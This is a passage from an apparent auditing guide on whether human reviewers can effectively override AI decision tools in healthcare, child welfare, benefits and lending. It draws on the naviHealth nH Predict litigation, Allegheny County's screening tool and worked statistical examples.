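*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account, but said she needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. That doesn't prove the test was unreasonable, since doctors also test to rule sepsis out.

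UC Davis replied that its protocols are recommended, not required, and that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. In both accounts the nurse contacts a doctor, but they differ on whether the doctor advises or gives permission. An auditor could look for alerts that nurses did not follow and check whether a doctor had approved each departure beforehand, how long the doctor took to answer, and what the nurse did in the meantime.

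In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24 per cent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17 per cent said they could override the system, 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent said they were not allowed to override it at all. These answers show what nurses believed the rules were, which may differ from their hospitals' written policies. Those beliefs also matter for an audit, because a nurse who thinks she needs permission will behave as if she does.

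Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an objection that took effect largely by luck. After a sepsis alert, the charge nurse ordered Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, to give a patient intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug instead. If the doctor had been in another room, Hart would have needed a quick way to reach one. The hospital declined to comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. The proposed Right to Override Act would require US healthcare facilities to provide a human override option for AI decisions, according to Senator Markey's office.

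### Supervisors' approvals in Allegheny County

Two accounts of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, discussed earlier for its faulty scores, differ on the supervisor's role. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, call workers made the decision themselves and needed a supervisor's approval only to close a report that the tool had labelled for mandatory investigation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) states that only supervisors make the decision, after a recommendation from the call worker. An auditor would have to establish which is correct before testing anything, because the supervisor checks the reviewer's override in the first account but is the reviewer in the second.

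Supervisors had to justify an override of the label in writing, and the county reviewed these overrides. From December 2016 to November 2018, the county investigated only 61 per cent of labelled reports, so the approval requirement did not block every override. But this figure covers only final decisions. To calculate how many of the call workers' overrides took effect, an auditor would also need to know how often supervisors refused a call worker's recommendation to close a labelled report.

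The county concluded that making investigation the default had barely increased agreement with the model, and it considered a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. It had reason to question the overrides because hospital data indicated that the labelled children faced a higher risk of serious injury, even though many were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse to staff. But pressing supervisors to agree more often would also discourage their correct overrides.

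The tool is still in use, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported that supervisors "regularly" overrode the defaults. It also cited interviews in which some call workers felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The county has widened its default of closing low-risk reports. In 2019, the default applied if the score was under 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. By April 2024, it applied to scores up to 12 and children aged 7 or over. Staff who want to investigate such a report need an override, so the change sent more disagreements through the escalation path. An auditor should repeat the tests below after a change like this.

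### Tracing overrides to the final outcome

When the auditor matched the bank's override log with its case system, the comparison stopped at the recorded decision. The tracing test continues until something happens to the applicant or claimant. Suppose an auditor is testing a benefits office:

1. The auditor defines the final outcome before drawing the sample. For a benefit claim, it might be the first three payments after the decision. A status of "approved" on the reviewer's screen is not enough.
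2. The auditor draws overrides at random from those old enough to have reached that outcome, including any that were missing from the log.
3. For each one, the auditor obtains the case history, the letters and the payment records directly from the systems that hold them.
4. The auditor lists every later change, and records who or what made it, when, and for what reason.
5. The auditor does the same for a sample of AI outputs that reviewers accepted.

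The record for four overrides might look like this:

| Reviewer's override | Later change | Who, when and why | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop payments" to "continue" | None | All three payments went out | Yes |
| "Refuse" to "award" | Back to "refuse" | Supervisor, after 2 days: "high risk score" | No |
| "Reduce" to "leave unchanged" | Reduced | Monthly rerun of the system, after 19 days, no reason | No |
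| "Refuse" to "award" | Back to "refuse" | Supervisor, after 6 days: payslip was a forgery | No |

The second and fourth overrides failed because a supervisor restored the refusal, but only the fourth reversal was based on a fact about the claimant.

The auditor also has to find out when the software records an override. If it records one only after a supervisor approves, a refused request may appear in the log as an agreement with the AI, and it will look as if supervisors approve every override. Reviewers may also ask a supervisor informally and drop the override if the supervisor says no. To find these cases, the auditor can search for cancelled requests and messages to supervisors, and ask reviewers when they last gave up on an override.

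### The override survival rate

Suppose the auditor traces 120 overrides to their final outcome. Supervisors reversed 30, and the system overwrote another 18 when it ran again. The override survival rate is the share still in force:

**(120 − 30 − 18) ÷ 120 = 72 ÷ 120 = 60 per cent**

The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method, is about 51 to 68 per cent. The auditor should decide beforehand how to count partial changes, such as when a reviewer restores a payment of £300 and a supervisor lowers it to £250.

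The two causes need different remedies. Nobody decided to undo the overrides in the 18 overwritten cases. The system probably recalculated each claim from the same data and replaced the reviewer's answer with its own. The auditor can check this by overriding a case in a test copy of the software and starting the monthly run. Reopening a case may be right if the claimant's income has changed, but the system should then send the case to a reviewer and leave the override in place until someone has looked at it.

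To interpret the 60 per cent survival rate for overrides, the auditor can compare it with the rate for accepted outputs. Suppose the auditor traces 300 accepted outputs and finds that 6 changed later, 3 of them because of a supervisor. Supervisors therefore reversed 25 per cent of the overrides but only 1 per cent of the acceptances. This gap may reflect how often they review each kind of decision rather than hostility to overrides, since they opened all 120 overrides but only 15 of the 300 acceptances. They changed 3 of those 15, or 20 per cent, so they may be about as strict with both, though 15 cases are few and supervisors may have opened them because of a complaint. The clearer problem is that supervisors hardly ever look at decisions that agree with the AI. The office could have them check a random sample of acceptances as well.

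### Telling a check from a veto

Supervisors are sometimes right to reverse a reviewer's override. Two reviewers may treat the same kind of claim differently, and a supervisor who sees both can make the decisions consistent. The fraud team may know something the reviewer doesn't, or the reviewer may be a friend of the claimant. Reviewers can also be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that judges in the Kentucky bail system overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. A supervisor who reads one case at a time could easily miss such a pattern, so somebody also has to compare overrides across groups.

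A supervisor's speed is weak evidence of whether a review was genuine. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers examined 1,345 cases that an AI system had flagged for an additional review, and recalled only 55 of the women. They read about 90 per cent of the cases at least as fast as a routine mammogram. They dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI could not take into account, though a log of their reading times might make them look careless.

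Auditors can get better evidence by having a panel decide the reversed cases without knowing what the AI, the reviewer or the supervisor chose. Suppose the panel sides with the reviewer in 19 of the 30 cases and with the supervisor in 11. The supervisors then did more harm than good, because they undid 19 good overrides and corrected 11 bad ones. Suppose the panel also reviews 30 of the 72 overrides that the supervisors left in place, in the same way, and sides with the reviewer in 26. The reversed overrides were then worse on average than those left in place, which suggests that the supervisors still exercised some judgement.

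The auditor can also look at whom the reversals affect. If 80 of the 120 overrides favoured the claimant, and supervisors reversed 28 of those but only 2 of the other 40, they may be protecting the budget. The reasons they recorded may help to settle this. "High risk score" repeats the AI's output, which the reviewer had already seen and rejected, whereas "payslip was a forgery" adds a fact. If most reasons just repeat the AI's output and the panel disagrees with most of the reversals, the second sign-off is a veto in practice.

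### Delay

An override can be upheld and still take effect too late to help the applicant. Suppose overrides at the bank take nine days to clear, while acceptances of the AI's decision take effect at once. An applicant who needed the loan to pay a deposit on day five gets no benefit from an approval on day nine. The officer also has to keep the case open and take calls from an anxious applicant, so they may hesitate to override next time.

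The auditor should measure the time from the reviewer's decision to its effect, separately for overrides and acceptances, and split the time for overrides into stages. If an override takes nine days because the case waits eight days for a team leader who reads it in 20 minutes, the bank needs more people who can sign, not a shorter form. The auditor should also check what happens if nobody signs. If the AI's refusal takes effect after ten days without a signature, a team leader can defeat an override by ignoring it.

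The auditor can test whether the escalation path deters officers by comparing loans on either side of the bank's £5,000 limit, above which a changed decision needs a second signature. Suppose two years of records contain 1,000 AI refusals for loans just below the limit and 1,000 just above, and officers overrode 45 of the first group but only 15 of the second. The applications should be similar, so the most likely explanation is that the signature requirement deters officers. The auditor should still use a blind re-review to confirm that the AI makes about as many errors on both sides of the limit, and look for officers who lower a loan to £4,999 to avoid the signature.

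Managers may not notice a delay unless somebody measures it. In late 2017, Allegheny's hotline was short of staff, and call workers began sorting reports into piles before running the risk tool. A week or two later, some reports they had judged not serious turned out to have high scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admitted that it had no monitoring and was lucky to find the problem. It now tracks the time from each report to the score and to the decision.

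### Authority to halt the system

An override corrects one case, but a systemic fault may affect hundreds. The EDPS checklist recommends "stop-the-line" authority for suspected systemic faults, meaning the right to halt the whole system without reprisal.

Suppose an officer at the bank notices at 10:05 that the system has confused pay before and after tax in three applications. The officer tells a team leader, who tells the head of lending, who halts the system at 14:20. The system handles about 190 applications in a seven-hour day, so it produces about 115 more outputs before the halt. The auditor can reconstruct such a timeline from a past incident, or run a drill in which a reviewer reports an invented fault and the people in the chain respond using a test copy of the system. The auditor should also check that the halt stops letters and payments already waiting to go out, and ask who can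 restart the system and on what evidence.

If nobody has ever halted the system, the auditor can examine its known faults. For example, if the system misread one type of payslip for three weeks, somebody may have noticed in the first few days. The auditor should ask who that was, whom they told, and why the system kept running. One possible reason is that staff feared the consequences of halting it.

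Managers will also be slow to halt a system that the organisation cannot manage without. At the benefits office in the earlier capacity calculation, each day of a halt would add 772 cases to the backlog. The office could prepare a partial halt that holds back only refusals and reductions, for use when the fault does not affect awards.

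## Rewards and penalties for overriding

The officer who approved the £8,000 loan took a small personal risk. If the applicant stops repaying, the bank's records will show that the officer overrode the AI, whereas a refusal would probably never have come up again. An auditor has to find out how overriding affects a reviewer's pay, rating and prospects, and compare that with what happens to a reviewer who accepts a wrong output.

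### When an override is worth the risk

Let *q* be the reviewer's belief, as a probability, that the AI is wrong. Let *k* be the effort of overriding, *Lo* the blame for a wrong override, and *La* the blame for letting an AI error pass, all measured on the same scale. A reviewer who overrides always spends the effort *k* and takes the blame *Lo* if the AI was right, so the expected cost is *k* + (1 − *q*) × *Lo*. Accepting the output has an expected cost of *q* × *La*. Overriding therefore costs the reviewer less only if:

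***q* > (*k* + *Lo*) ÷ (*La* + *Lo*)**

| Effort (*k*) | Blame for a wrong override (*Lo*) | Blame for accepting an error (*La*) | How sure the reviewer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 92% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | More than 100% |

In the top row, a reviewer who is 80 per cent sure that the AI is wrong is still better off accepting its output. If the reviewer's beliefs are accurate, 80 out of 100 such decisions will be wrong. Raising the blame for accepting an error from 2 to 10 lowers the threshold for overriding to 55 per cent. That is close to the 50 per cent threshold that would be best for applicants if missed errors and unnecessary changes did equal harm. In the bottom row, the effort of overriding outweighs the blame for accepting an error, so even a reviewer who is certain that the AI is wrong has no personal reason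 to object.

The 92 per cent threshold can arise even when a manager blames both mistakes equally, because reviewers also consider how likely each mistake is to be noticed. Suppose the manager assigns 20 units of blame to any wrong decision that is discovered. Suppose also that half of wrongly approved loans are discovered, when the borrower stops paying, but only a tenth of wrongful refusals are. An officer thinking of changing a refusal to an approval then faces an expected blame of 10 for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong acceptance. The bank would have to look for wrongful refusals, for instance through regular blind re-review, because telling the manager to be fairer would not make them more likely to be discovered.

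Few reviewers do this calculation, and many will take a risk for an applicant they believe in. Auditors also can't quantify blame. But the formula shows which facts to collect, and an auditor can ask officers directly how sure they would need to be before overriding a refusal.

### Who gets the blame in a lawsuit

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how people outside the organisation assign blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed it, compared with about 73 per cent when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 64 and 79 per cent.

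If blame were proportional to the two brain-bleed figures and overriding took no effort, the threshold would be 73 ÷ (73 + 50), or 59 per cent. This distortion is much milder than the one in the top row of the table. The comparison is rough, because the radiologist missed a disease in both versions. A radiologist who overrode the AI by recalling a healthy patient whom it had cleared would probably attract less blame.

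Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the radiologist's disadvantage in the brain-bleed case. A bank could likewise give managers the AI's error rate whenever they review an override that went wrong. Otherwise they may assume that the officer ignored a system that is almost always right.

An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), suggests that doctors' risk of liability also depends on what the AI advises. Doctors could reduce this risk by accepting an AI system's advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended unusual care, they gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care instead.

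Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would. Loan officers are also less likely than doctors to be sued personally, and the penalties they have to fear come mostly from their employer.

### naviHealth's 1 per cent target

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, is the best-documented case of an employer accused of punishing staff who disagreed with an algorithm. It manages care for people with Medicare Advantage, a form of taxpayer-funded health insurance run by private companies, mainly for older people. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

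Case managers, often nurses or therapists, collected the patient's records, ran the tool, and pressed for more care or recommended that the insurer stop paying. A physician then made the final decision. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, case managers had a target in 2022 of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. For 2023 the target was less than 1 per cent. naviHealth calculated the figure across a group of patients, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay for no more than 101.

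This left case managers little room to disagree with the tool. One case manager had 27 patients, and the tool had predicted a stay of 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted the same for all 27, the total would be 459 days, 1 per cent of which is about four and a half days. One patient who needed an extra week would put the case manager over the limit unless others left early. Some did, and these "short stays" counted towards the 2023 target. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the change from 3 to 1 per cent may overstate how much the target tightened.

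Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Others said managers questioned whether people who repeatedly departed from the prediction needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show whether missing that target alone would have led to her dismissal.

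UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said medical directors decide on denials using Medicare's criteria, and that it considers many factors when assessing staff. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. If a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

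Both accounts therefore include a target and a supervisor who follows up when someone misses it, but they differ on what happened next. Even a polite inquiry can discourage people from overriding the prediction if supervisors ask for reasons only when a patient stays longer than predicted.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that employees who deviate from the prediction "are disciplined and terminated". It cites STAT's reporting for this, so an auditor should not count the two as independent evidence. The complaint is also the source of the often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) explains that this figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Patients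 with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

The company told Healthcare Dive at the time that the lawsuit had no merit. By early 2026 the two sides were arguing about personnel records. In its *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth Group offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It argued that the performance measures for care coordinators, the case managers in STAT's account, were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny requests.

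But a penalty lower down can still affect the final decision. If a coordinator is afraid to recommend a longer stay, the medical director may never see the argument for one, even if the director's own pay is neutral. At the bank, paying team leaders a flat salary would not help much if the officers below them lost a bonus for every override.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to produce documents on performance, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. It applies to all coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The judge refused to extend the order to the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee because the plaintiffs had not shown a strong enough reason for such a broad request.

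The order settles which documents are relevant, not whether the allegations are true, and UnitedHealth still denies them. Its Optum division says in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that qualified physicians, not AI, decide what care is medically necessary.

Later rulings have dealt mainly with timing and legal arguments. A judge gave the company until 29 April to hand over the documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). On 1 September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let the company amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The amendment adds a defence under the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits damages based on prices filed with a regulator. The defence does not concern how naviHealth treated its staff, and no court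 has yet ruled on that.

UnitedHealth said it had used the tool only since July 2019 and wanted to exclude anything earlier. The judge still went back to 2017, holding that changes in incentives, discipline, evaluations and denials around July 2019 could be circumstantial evidence. An auditor can similarly compare the scorecards from the year before an AI system was introduced with those from the year after.

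### Reading scorecards, bonus rules and contracts

An auditor who searched for the word "override" would miss a target like naviHealth's. The 2023 document instructed the case manager to "ensure appropriate utilization" and set a permitted variance from the predicted stay. A better method is to check whether each measure would get worse if the reviewer correctly changed an AI output.

| Document | A penalty it might contain |
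|---|---|
| Reviewer's scorecard | A daily case target that makes no allowance for the time an override takes |
| Bonus rules | A deduction for bad loans that applies only if the officer overrode the AI |
| Manager's targets | A bonus for the share of cases that close without a second signature |
| Supplier's contract | A guarantee against losses that covers only loans the AI recommended |

Auditors can find some of these penalties only by calculating them. Suppose the bank's loan officers have time for 120 cases a day, and an override takes three minutes longer than an agreement, largely because of the written reason. An officer who overrides 4 per cent of cases makes about five overrides a day. These take an extra 14 minutes, enough time for about four cases, so the officer completes only about 116. If the bonus starts at 118, this officer misses it, while a colleague who agrees with everything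 gets it. Such a penalty can arise without anyone intending it. The bank could fix it by giving extra credit for overridden cases or by dropping the daily target.

Supplier contracts can give managers a reason to discourage overrides. When naviHealth was new, it offered to manage insurers' patients after they left hospital and share in any savings, according to STAT. A supplier with such a contract earns more when stays are shorter. At the bank, a supplier's guarantee that covers only loans the AI recommended would make a wrong override cost more than a wrong acceptance. The head of lending would then have good reason to question overrides more closely, so the auditor should take the matter to whoever can renegotiate the contract.

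Written rules may also differ from practice. A scorecard can contain a target that managers ignore, or omit one they mention every week. To check, the auditor can recalculate last year's bonuses from the rules and compare the results with what the bank paid. If 34 of 40 officers received the calculated amount, the auditor should ask who adjusted the other six bonuses and whether those six officers' override rates are similar.

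### Comparing how managers treat the same mistake

The most direct way to test for unequal blame is to compare similar errors that followed an override with those that followed an acceptance. Defaulted loans suit this test well. The auditor can compare loans that officers approved against the AI's recommendation with loans that the AI also recommended approving. The auditor matches the cases by the size of the loss, the officer's experience and how long the default took to come to light, then records what happened to each officer over the following six months, which might be anything from an awkward conversation to a lower rating.

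Suppose the auditor finds 30 such pairs. In 17, both officers were treated the same. In 11, only the officer who had overridden the AI faced any consequence, and in 2, only the officer who had agreed with it did. If managers treated the two mistakes alike, the 13 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

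Managers may say that the overriding officers deserved to be penalized because they dismissed a warning. The auditor can have a panel re-review the 11 files blind, with the defaults also hidden, and decide whether the evidence supported a loan. If the panel would have approved nine of them, most of these officers were penalized for reasonable decisions that turned out badly. If it would have approved only two, the managers have a point. Even then, the panel should also read the files of the officers who agreed with the AI, because they had the same duty to assess the case.

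This comparison leaves out wrongful refusals, which rarely come to light. To cover them, the auditor can start with successful appeals. In the earlier example, officers agreed with 15 wrongful refusals even though the files contained evidence against refusing. If managers cannot recall speaking to any of the officers about those cases, officers face almost no blame for accepting a wrongful refusal.

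A bank with few matching errors can test its team leaders with written incidents. The auditor prepares two versions of each incident, identical except for whether the officer overrode the AI or agreed with it. Each team leader reads several incidents, with the version of each chosen at random, and says what they would do about the officer. Team leaders will probably guess that someone is checking their fairness and answer more evenly than they would at work. A clear difference in answers between the two versions would therefore be strong evidence that they treat overrides differently, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that they don't.

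### Interviews and missing records

Disciplinary records are a poor guide to milder penalties. In its dispute with the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth Group argued that searching naviHealth's personnel records would be burdensome and probably futile. It said that naviHealth kept these records in at least three databases, that they did not include managers' notes, and that an informal reprimand might not appear in an employee's file at all. Many employers could truthfully say the same, so an auditor who finds no disciplinary action for overriding has only weak evidence that employees were not penalized for it.

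Staff can fill some of the gaps if they feel safe talking. The interviewer should come from outside the reviewers' management line and speak to everyone on a team, so that nobody stands out for having talked. People who left in the past two years are also worth finding because they have less to lose, though they still take some risk. Several former naviHealth employees spoke to STAT only anonymously because they feared professional or legal consequences.

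Questions about events are more useful than questions about culture. The auditor might ask:

- When did a manager last question one of your overrides, and what did they say?
- When did a manager last question a case in which you agreed with the AI?
- Have you ever accepted an output that you thought was wrong? What would have happened if you had changed it?
- Who on the team overrides most often, and how do managers talk about that person?

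If 12 of 15 officers remember a manager questioning an override and only one remembers a manager questioning a decision to agree with the AI, the auditor has evidence that managers discourage overrides, but not enough to conclude that they do. Officers may be repeating one well-known story, and someone who left on bad terms may exaggerate. If three officers separately describe a meeting in May at which a manager read out the names of the people with the most overrides, the auditor can check the log to see whether those people's override rates fell in June while other teams' rates did not.

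The auditor should not promise more confidentiality than the organisation can deliver. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce, among other things, its internal AI Review Board's documents about the oversight of nH Predict. A court might also order an organisation to produce an auditor's notes. It is safer to leave names out of the notes where possible, and to tell people beforehand who could see what they say.

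### Promotions and override rates

In a large organisation, an auditor can check whether frequent overriders have worse careers. Suppose the auditor splits a lender's 200 reviewers in half by override rate and finds that, over two years, the lender promoted 8 of the 100 frequent overriders and 18 of the 100 others. If promotion had nothing to do with overriding, a gap of at least 10 percentage points in either direction would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. A stricter test, which allows for the small number of promotions, gives about 6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points, so the evidence suggests a difference, but it could be trivial or very large.

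Nor does the gap show that managers punish overriding. The two groups may differ in something else that affects promotion, which statisticians call confounding. Newcomers might override more often because they have not yet learned to trust the system, and the lender might never promote anyone in their first two years:

| | Frequent overriders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| In their first two years | 60, none promoted | 10, none promoted |
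| Longer-serving | 40, of whom 8 promoted | 90, of whom 18 promoted |
| Promotion rate among longer-serving staff | 20% | 20% |

The gap in promotion rates between frequent overriders and other staff disappears when only people eligible for promotion are compared. Confounding can also hide a penalty. If the frequent overriders were mostly experienced staff, they should have been promoted more often than the others, so equal rates would suggest a penalty.

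The auditor therefore compares people with similar experience, in similar jobs and branches. Comparing only reviewers with the same performance rating could hide the penalty that the auditor is looking for, because managers may have lowered the ratings of people who overrode the AI. People who override badly should not expect promotion, so it is better to adjust for accuracy, if the organisation has a measure of it that does not depend on the managers' opinion, such as a panel's verdict on a sample of each person's decisions.

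The comparison must also include people who have left. If the data omitted five frequent overriders who resigned after poor reviews, frequent overriders as a group would look more successful than they were.

Most teams are too small for these tests. In a team of ten with five frequent overriders, suppose both promotions go to the other five. That would happen 22 per cent of the time even if managers chose at random. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between promotion rates of 8 and 18 per cent, an auditor would need about 175 people in each group. Combining several years of promotions helps less than it seems to, because the same people appear repeatedly.

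An auditor of the bank's 40 officers should rely on scorecards, matched errors and interviews, and read individual histories closely. Suppose an officer had good ratings for four years, began overriding more often in March and received a poor rating in June. If a panel agreed with most of the overrides, the auditor has good reason to ask the manager what changed.

### Legal protection for people who override

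The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, which organise people's paid work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Article 10(2) requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee these decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects these staff from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for carrying out this function.

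On an ordinary reading, "other adverse treatment" includes a lost bonus or a poor rating. The text does not distinguish overrides that prove right from those that prove wrong. But it protects people only when they "exercise their functions", which would hardly cover an employee who restored a friend's suspended account as a favour.

It is less clear who has this protection. Article 10(2) refers to people the platform has put in charge of overseeing and evaluating the effects of automated decisions. Article 10(5) separately requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A platform might argue that an employee who handles individual suspensions works in operations and has no oversight function. An auditor can ask for a list of the people the platform considers protected and compare it with the list of people who can change a decision. If the second list is much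 longer, most reviewers may have no protection, and the platform could remove the doubt by covering them all in its own policy.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive's requirements into national law. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, Wray (2026) stresses that governments have considerable leeway in how they do so. Auditors should therefore work from the national text and check whom it protects, how it defines adverse treatment, and who has to prove the reason for a dismissal. If a country has missed the deadline, the Directive generally does not yet bind private employers, so the auditor can report a gap against its requirements but not a breach of them.

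The Directive does not cover a bank's loan officers, because a bank is not a digital labour platform. Wray urges governments to extend the rights concerning algorithmic management to all workers, and an auditor in the EU should check whether national law has done so. Where the law does not provide these rights, an organisation can adopt the principle voluntarily. Its policy might state that no reviewer will lose pay, standing or employment because of an override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. The auditor can then ask reviewers whether they have heard of the policy, and look for anyone who has tried to rely on it.

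### Holding reviewers to account

No organisation can shield staff from penalties for every override, because some overrides are careless, biased or favours to friends. Applicants deserve protection from these as much as from a faulty AI system. Accountability can also improve review. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, it did so for the students but not for the airline pilots.

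Even excellent judgement produces some wrong overrides. Suppose a loan officer overrides 20 of the AI's refusals, and in each case the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that the AI is wrong. On average, 14 of the overrides will be right and 6 wrong. A colleague who accepted all 20 refusals would leave 14 errors in place. But the six bad loans come to light and most of the 14 wrongful refusals don't, so a manager who counts known mistakes will find six for the better officer and few or none for the colleague.

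Managers should therefore judge an override by the evidence available at the time, and apply the same standard to decisions to agree with the AI. An officer who can point to a payslip and a contract has a defence even if the borrower defaults. One who repeatedly cannot give any reason needs retraining, and in a serious case discipline, however the decisions turned out. An auditor can check whether managers apply this standard by reading the files of the last ten officers criticised over a decision. If the managers' notes describe only the loss and never what the officer knew, the managers are punishing officers for bad luck as well as bad judgement.

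Some organisations may be tempted to solve the problem by paying people to override. If *R* is the reward for each override, the threshold becomes:

***q* > (*k* + *Lo* − *R*) ÷ (*La* + *Lo*)**

If an officer has an effort of 1 and expects blame of 10 for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong acceptance, a reward of 5 for each override lowers the threshold from 92 to 50 per cent, so the officer overrides when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. The same reward lowers the threshold to zero for a more confident colleague who expects a blame of only 4 for a wrong override, and that colleague gains by overriding whenever there is any chance that the AI is wrong. The bank cannot see how much blame each officer expects, so it cannot set a reward that suits them all. Officers would also learn to collect the reward by overriding on small loans and borderline scores, as they would to meet a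 target for the override rate.

Paying officers for correct decisions, whether or not those decisions match the AI's, avoids this but requires a reliable measure of correctness. Loan defaults are not enough because they reveal only wrongful approvals, not wrongful refusals. Blind re-review covers both, but a bank can afford it for perhaps 20 cases per officer each year, which is too few to base an individual's bonus on.

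Most organisations should probably keep overrides and agreements with the AI out of individual pay, give reviewers credit for the extra time an override takes, and spend more effort on finding errors that reviewers accepted. Managers could, for example, discuss one wrongly accepted output with the team for every override they question. An auditor could check a few months of meeting notes to see whether they do.

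## Combining the results into an audit opinion

An auditor's tests may produce results that seem to contradict each other. For example, loan officers might catch most planted errors but change hardly any live recommendations, or make good overrides that never reach the applicant. Comparing the conflicting results often shows where the process fails.

### Patterns and their likely causes

| Results | Likely causes | Test that would separate them |
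|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch planted errors but rarely override live cases | Fear of penalties, or too little time | Compare override rates for similar cases on quiet and busy days. A rise on quiet days points to time, and no change points to penalties |
| Reviewers miss planted errors despite training | A screen that hides the evidence, or lost skill | Give reviewers the complete file. Right answers point to the screen, and wrong ones to skill or automation bias |
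| Reviewers override often but wrongly | Distrust of the AI, or a target for the override rate | Suspend the target for one team. If its overrides fall, the target was producing them |
| Overrides are sound but do not survive | Supervisors who follow the AI, or software that restores its output | Find out who or what changed each case, then have supervisors decide the reversed cases again without seeing the AI's output |
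| Reviewers rarely override, and blind re-review finds few errors | An accurate AI, or blind reviewers with the same blind spots as the officers | Plant errors of several known types |

A high catch rate alongside a low override rate can mean different things depending on how the test was run. If the planted errors came through the normal queue and officers could not tell they were planted, workload and fear of blame affected both results and can't explain the gap. The AI may make few errors, or the planted ones may have been too easy. If blind re-review shows that the live cases did contain errors, and officers took the test in a quiet room or knew that the results would not count against them, workload and fear of blame become the most likely explanations.

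If officers miss planted errors, the auditor can test three explanations at once by preparing each case in three versions. Each officer sees a given case in only one version. With 30 answers per version, the number of right answers might look like this:

| Normal screen, with the AI's output | Complete file, with the AI's output | Complete file, without the AI's output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
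| 12 | 24 | 25 | The screen hides the evidence |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | Officers defer to the AI |
| 12 | 13 | 14 | Officers lack the skill |

A gap of fewer than about eight answers could easily be chance. Poor results on the complete file show that officers lack the skill now, but not whether they ever had it.

When supervisors re-decide cases in which they reversed an officer's override, the auditor should hide the officer's decision as well as the AI's output, since an override reveals what the AI recommended. If supervisors now agree with the officer in, say, 15 of 20 such cases, the AI's output was probably swaying them. If they reach the same answer as before, the auditor should look at the supervisors' own targets and budgets.

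### How a target produces overrides

Officers can meet a target for the override rate without reading any files. Suppose the bank's officers handle 10,000 cases, the AI's recommendation is wrong in 500 of them, and compliance then publishes its target range of 3 to 6 per cent. To reach the minimum, officers change another 150 recommendations on small loans and borderline scores, and 15 of these changes happen to correct an error.

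| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1.5% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 110 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| Correct outputs changed | 40 of 9,500 | 175 of 9,500 |
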